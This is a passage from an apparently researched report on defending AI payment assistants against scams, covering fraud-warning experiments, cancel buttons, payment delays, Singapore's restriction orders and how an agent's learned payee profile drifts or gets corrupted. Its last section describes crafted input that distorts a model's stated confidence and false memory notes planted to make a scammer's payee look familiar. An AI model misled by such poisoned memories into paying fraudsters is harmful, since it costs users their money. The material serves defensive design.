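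In most scams, the victim makes the payment, so the scammer doesn't need to steal an account. This was true of 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026. A deceived user has their own phone and fingerprint, and wants the payment to go through. *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a Payment Systems Regulator review by Axiom Economics, explains that scammers exploit trust, apparent bargains and time pressure. By the time people reach the payment screen, they may already be committed to the purchase. A deviation trigger may well detect the new payee, but the user will say yes when the agent asks whether to proceed.

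Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested whether different warnings could stop people from paying fraudsters. In a simulated banking app, 8,958 UK adults each handled three payment requests, one of them fraudulent, and earned rewards for paying only the legitimate ones. With ordinary warnings, 22% paid the fraudster. Messages that emphasised possible losses and other people's behaviour reduced this to about 18%, but the effect was no longer significant when the fraudulent request came third.

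Prominent buttons to cancel or postpone the payment worked much better. Combined with warnings shown only for risky payments, they cut the share of people who paid the fraudster to 4%. Targeted warnings without the buttons did not significantly reduce fraud, so people seem to need an easy way to stop a payment more than they need information.

The buttons also reduced the share of legitimate payments that people completed, from 57% to 50%. This matters more in ordinary use, where fraud is much rarer than the experiment's one payment in three. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent and the percentages stayed the same, the buttons would stop about 390 legitimate payments for each fraud they prevented. The true number may be lower, because participants knew that some requests might be false and were probably more suspicious than usual. An assistant could show the buttons only for payments that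 are unusual for the user, although Akesson and colleagues did not use people's payment histories to decide which payments were risky.

A delay would counter the time pressure. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025*, 83% of UK adults said they would accept slight delays in exchange for protection from fraud. A user could decide in advance that any first payment above €500 must wait a day, with no exceptions on the day itself, though this would make the roofer's deposit a day late.

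Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to restrict the bank accounts of someone they reasonably believe is about to send money to a scammer, even if that person sincerely wants to send it. They can do this only as a last resort, after attempts to convince the person have failed, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). An order lasts up to 30 days, the police can extend it up to five times, and the person can appeal. The police had issued only 12 orders by mid-February 2026, according to the ministry's *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), and two of these had been extended five times. An agent's developer has neither this authority nor an appeals process, so delaying the transfer or calling a relative the user has named in advance is more appropriate than refusing.

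A successful scam also corrupts the profile, because the scammer becomes a familiar payee. The Singapore police report that people who impersonate a victim's friends may ask for more transfers after the first. An assistant should therefore treat a payee as new for perhaps 30 days after the first payment, which gives the user time to discover the fraud. The assistant would also ask again about legitimate payments in that period, such as a roofer's second instalment.

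### What each defence costs in adaptation

Every protection against false changes also slows the profile's adjustment to real ones. Suppose the user's weekly orders rise permanently from €80 to €120, and the assistant asks about any order more than €30 above the average. If the average has a half-life of four orders and no protection, the assistant asks twice before the average rises to within €30 of the new orders.

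| Defence | Questions after the rise | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only from authenticated approvals, here every fourth order | 8 | Payments by deceived users |
| Moving the average by at most €1 per order | 10 | Slow changes over several years |
| Comparing the profile with a fixed older copy | 3 | Changes too small to trigger the comparison |
| Letting the user inspect and reset the record | 2, or more after a reset | Anything the user doesn't notice |
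| A hard cap of €100 per order | 1 if the user raises the cap, otherwise one a week | Any loss below the cap |

Authentication keeps a thief's choices out of the profile, as long as the thief can't pass the check. Requiring a fingerprint for every order would help the agent learn the user's habits faster, but users would also come to approve orders with less thought.

A limit on each update is the slowest of these defences to adapt, but it works regardless of who supplies the records. If each order can raise the average by at most €1, even someone who controls every entry can raise it by only €52 in a year of weekly orders. The eight extra questions cost the user €4, which is a small amount if large changes are rare. This kind of limit can't be applied to payees, because a payee is either on the list or not.

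The older copy has to stay fixed until the user confirms that their habits have changed. Suppose the assistant raises an alarm when the current average is more than €15 above the copy. The drift of €0.50 a week in the first example would trigger it after about 30 weeks. If the assistant instead always compared the profile with its version from six months earlier, the difference would stay at €13 and the alarm would never sound. With prices rising by 5% a year, a fixed copy would lead to about one extra question every three and a half years. It would also keep old personal data for longer, though an average and a list of payees are enough for this purpose.

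Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's memories, delete any they don't recognise and clear the memory from time to time. Few people will read a year of entries, so a list of the past month's changes would be more practical. Deleting an entry should also remove the conclusions and habits the agent derived from it, or error reproduction may bring it back. A full reset returns the user to a cold start. For a user with 12 regular payees, the agent would have to ask at least 12 questions, at a total cost of at least €6. Labels allow a smaller reset, such as removing only what the agent decided. A reset should require proof of identity, because a thief would also benefit from an empty record.

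A hard cap that the user's past behaviour can't raise, as in the layered design, still applies when all the other defences fail, but it doesn't stop most scams. In the UK survey, 60% of recent victims had lost less than £200, which many users' caps would allow.

Labels and a fixed copy of the baseline are the best defences to start with, since they add few questions for the user and make the other defences work better. The limit on updates is most useful when outsiders or the agent supply most of the records.

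### Misleading the agent's confidence

Outsiders can also manipulate self-uncertainty. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that crafted input can significantly distort the confidence language models state in words. That effect can end with the input, while a corrupted profile affects every later decision until someone repairs it.

One false memory can also stop both triggers from working. If a note falsely records years of dealings between the user and a company, the model may become more confident about paying it, and the payment may also look familiar. A developer can keep the triggers independent by calculating the deviation score in ordinary code, from labelled payments rather than notes the language model wrote. A false note could still mislead the model, but it would not add the company to the list of payees.
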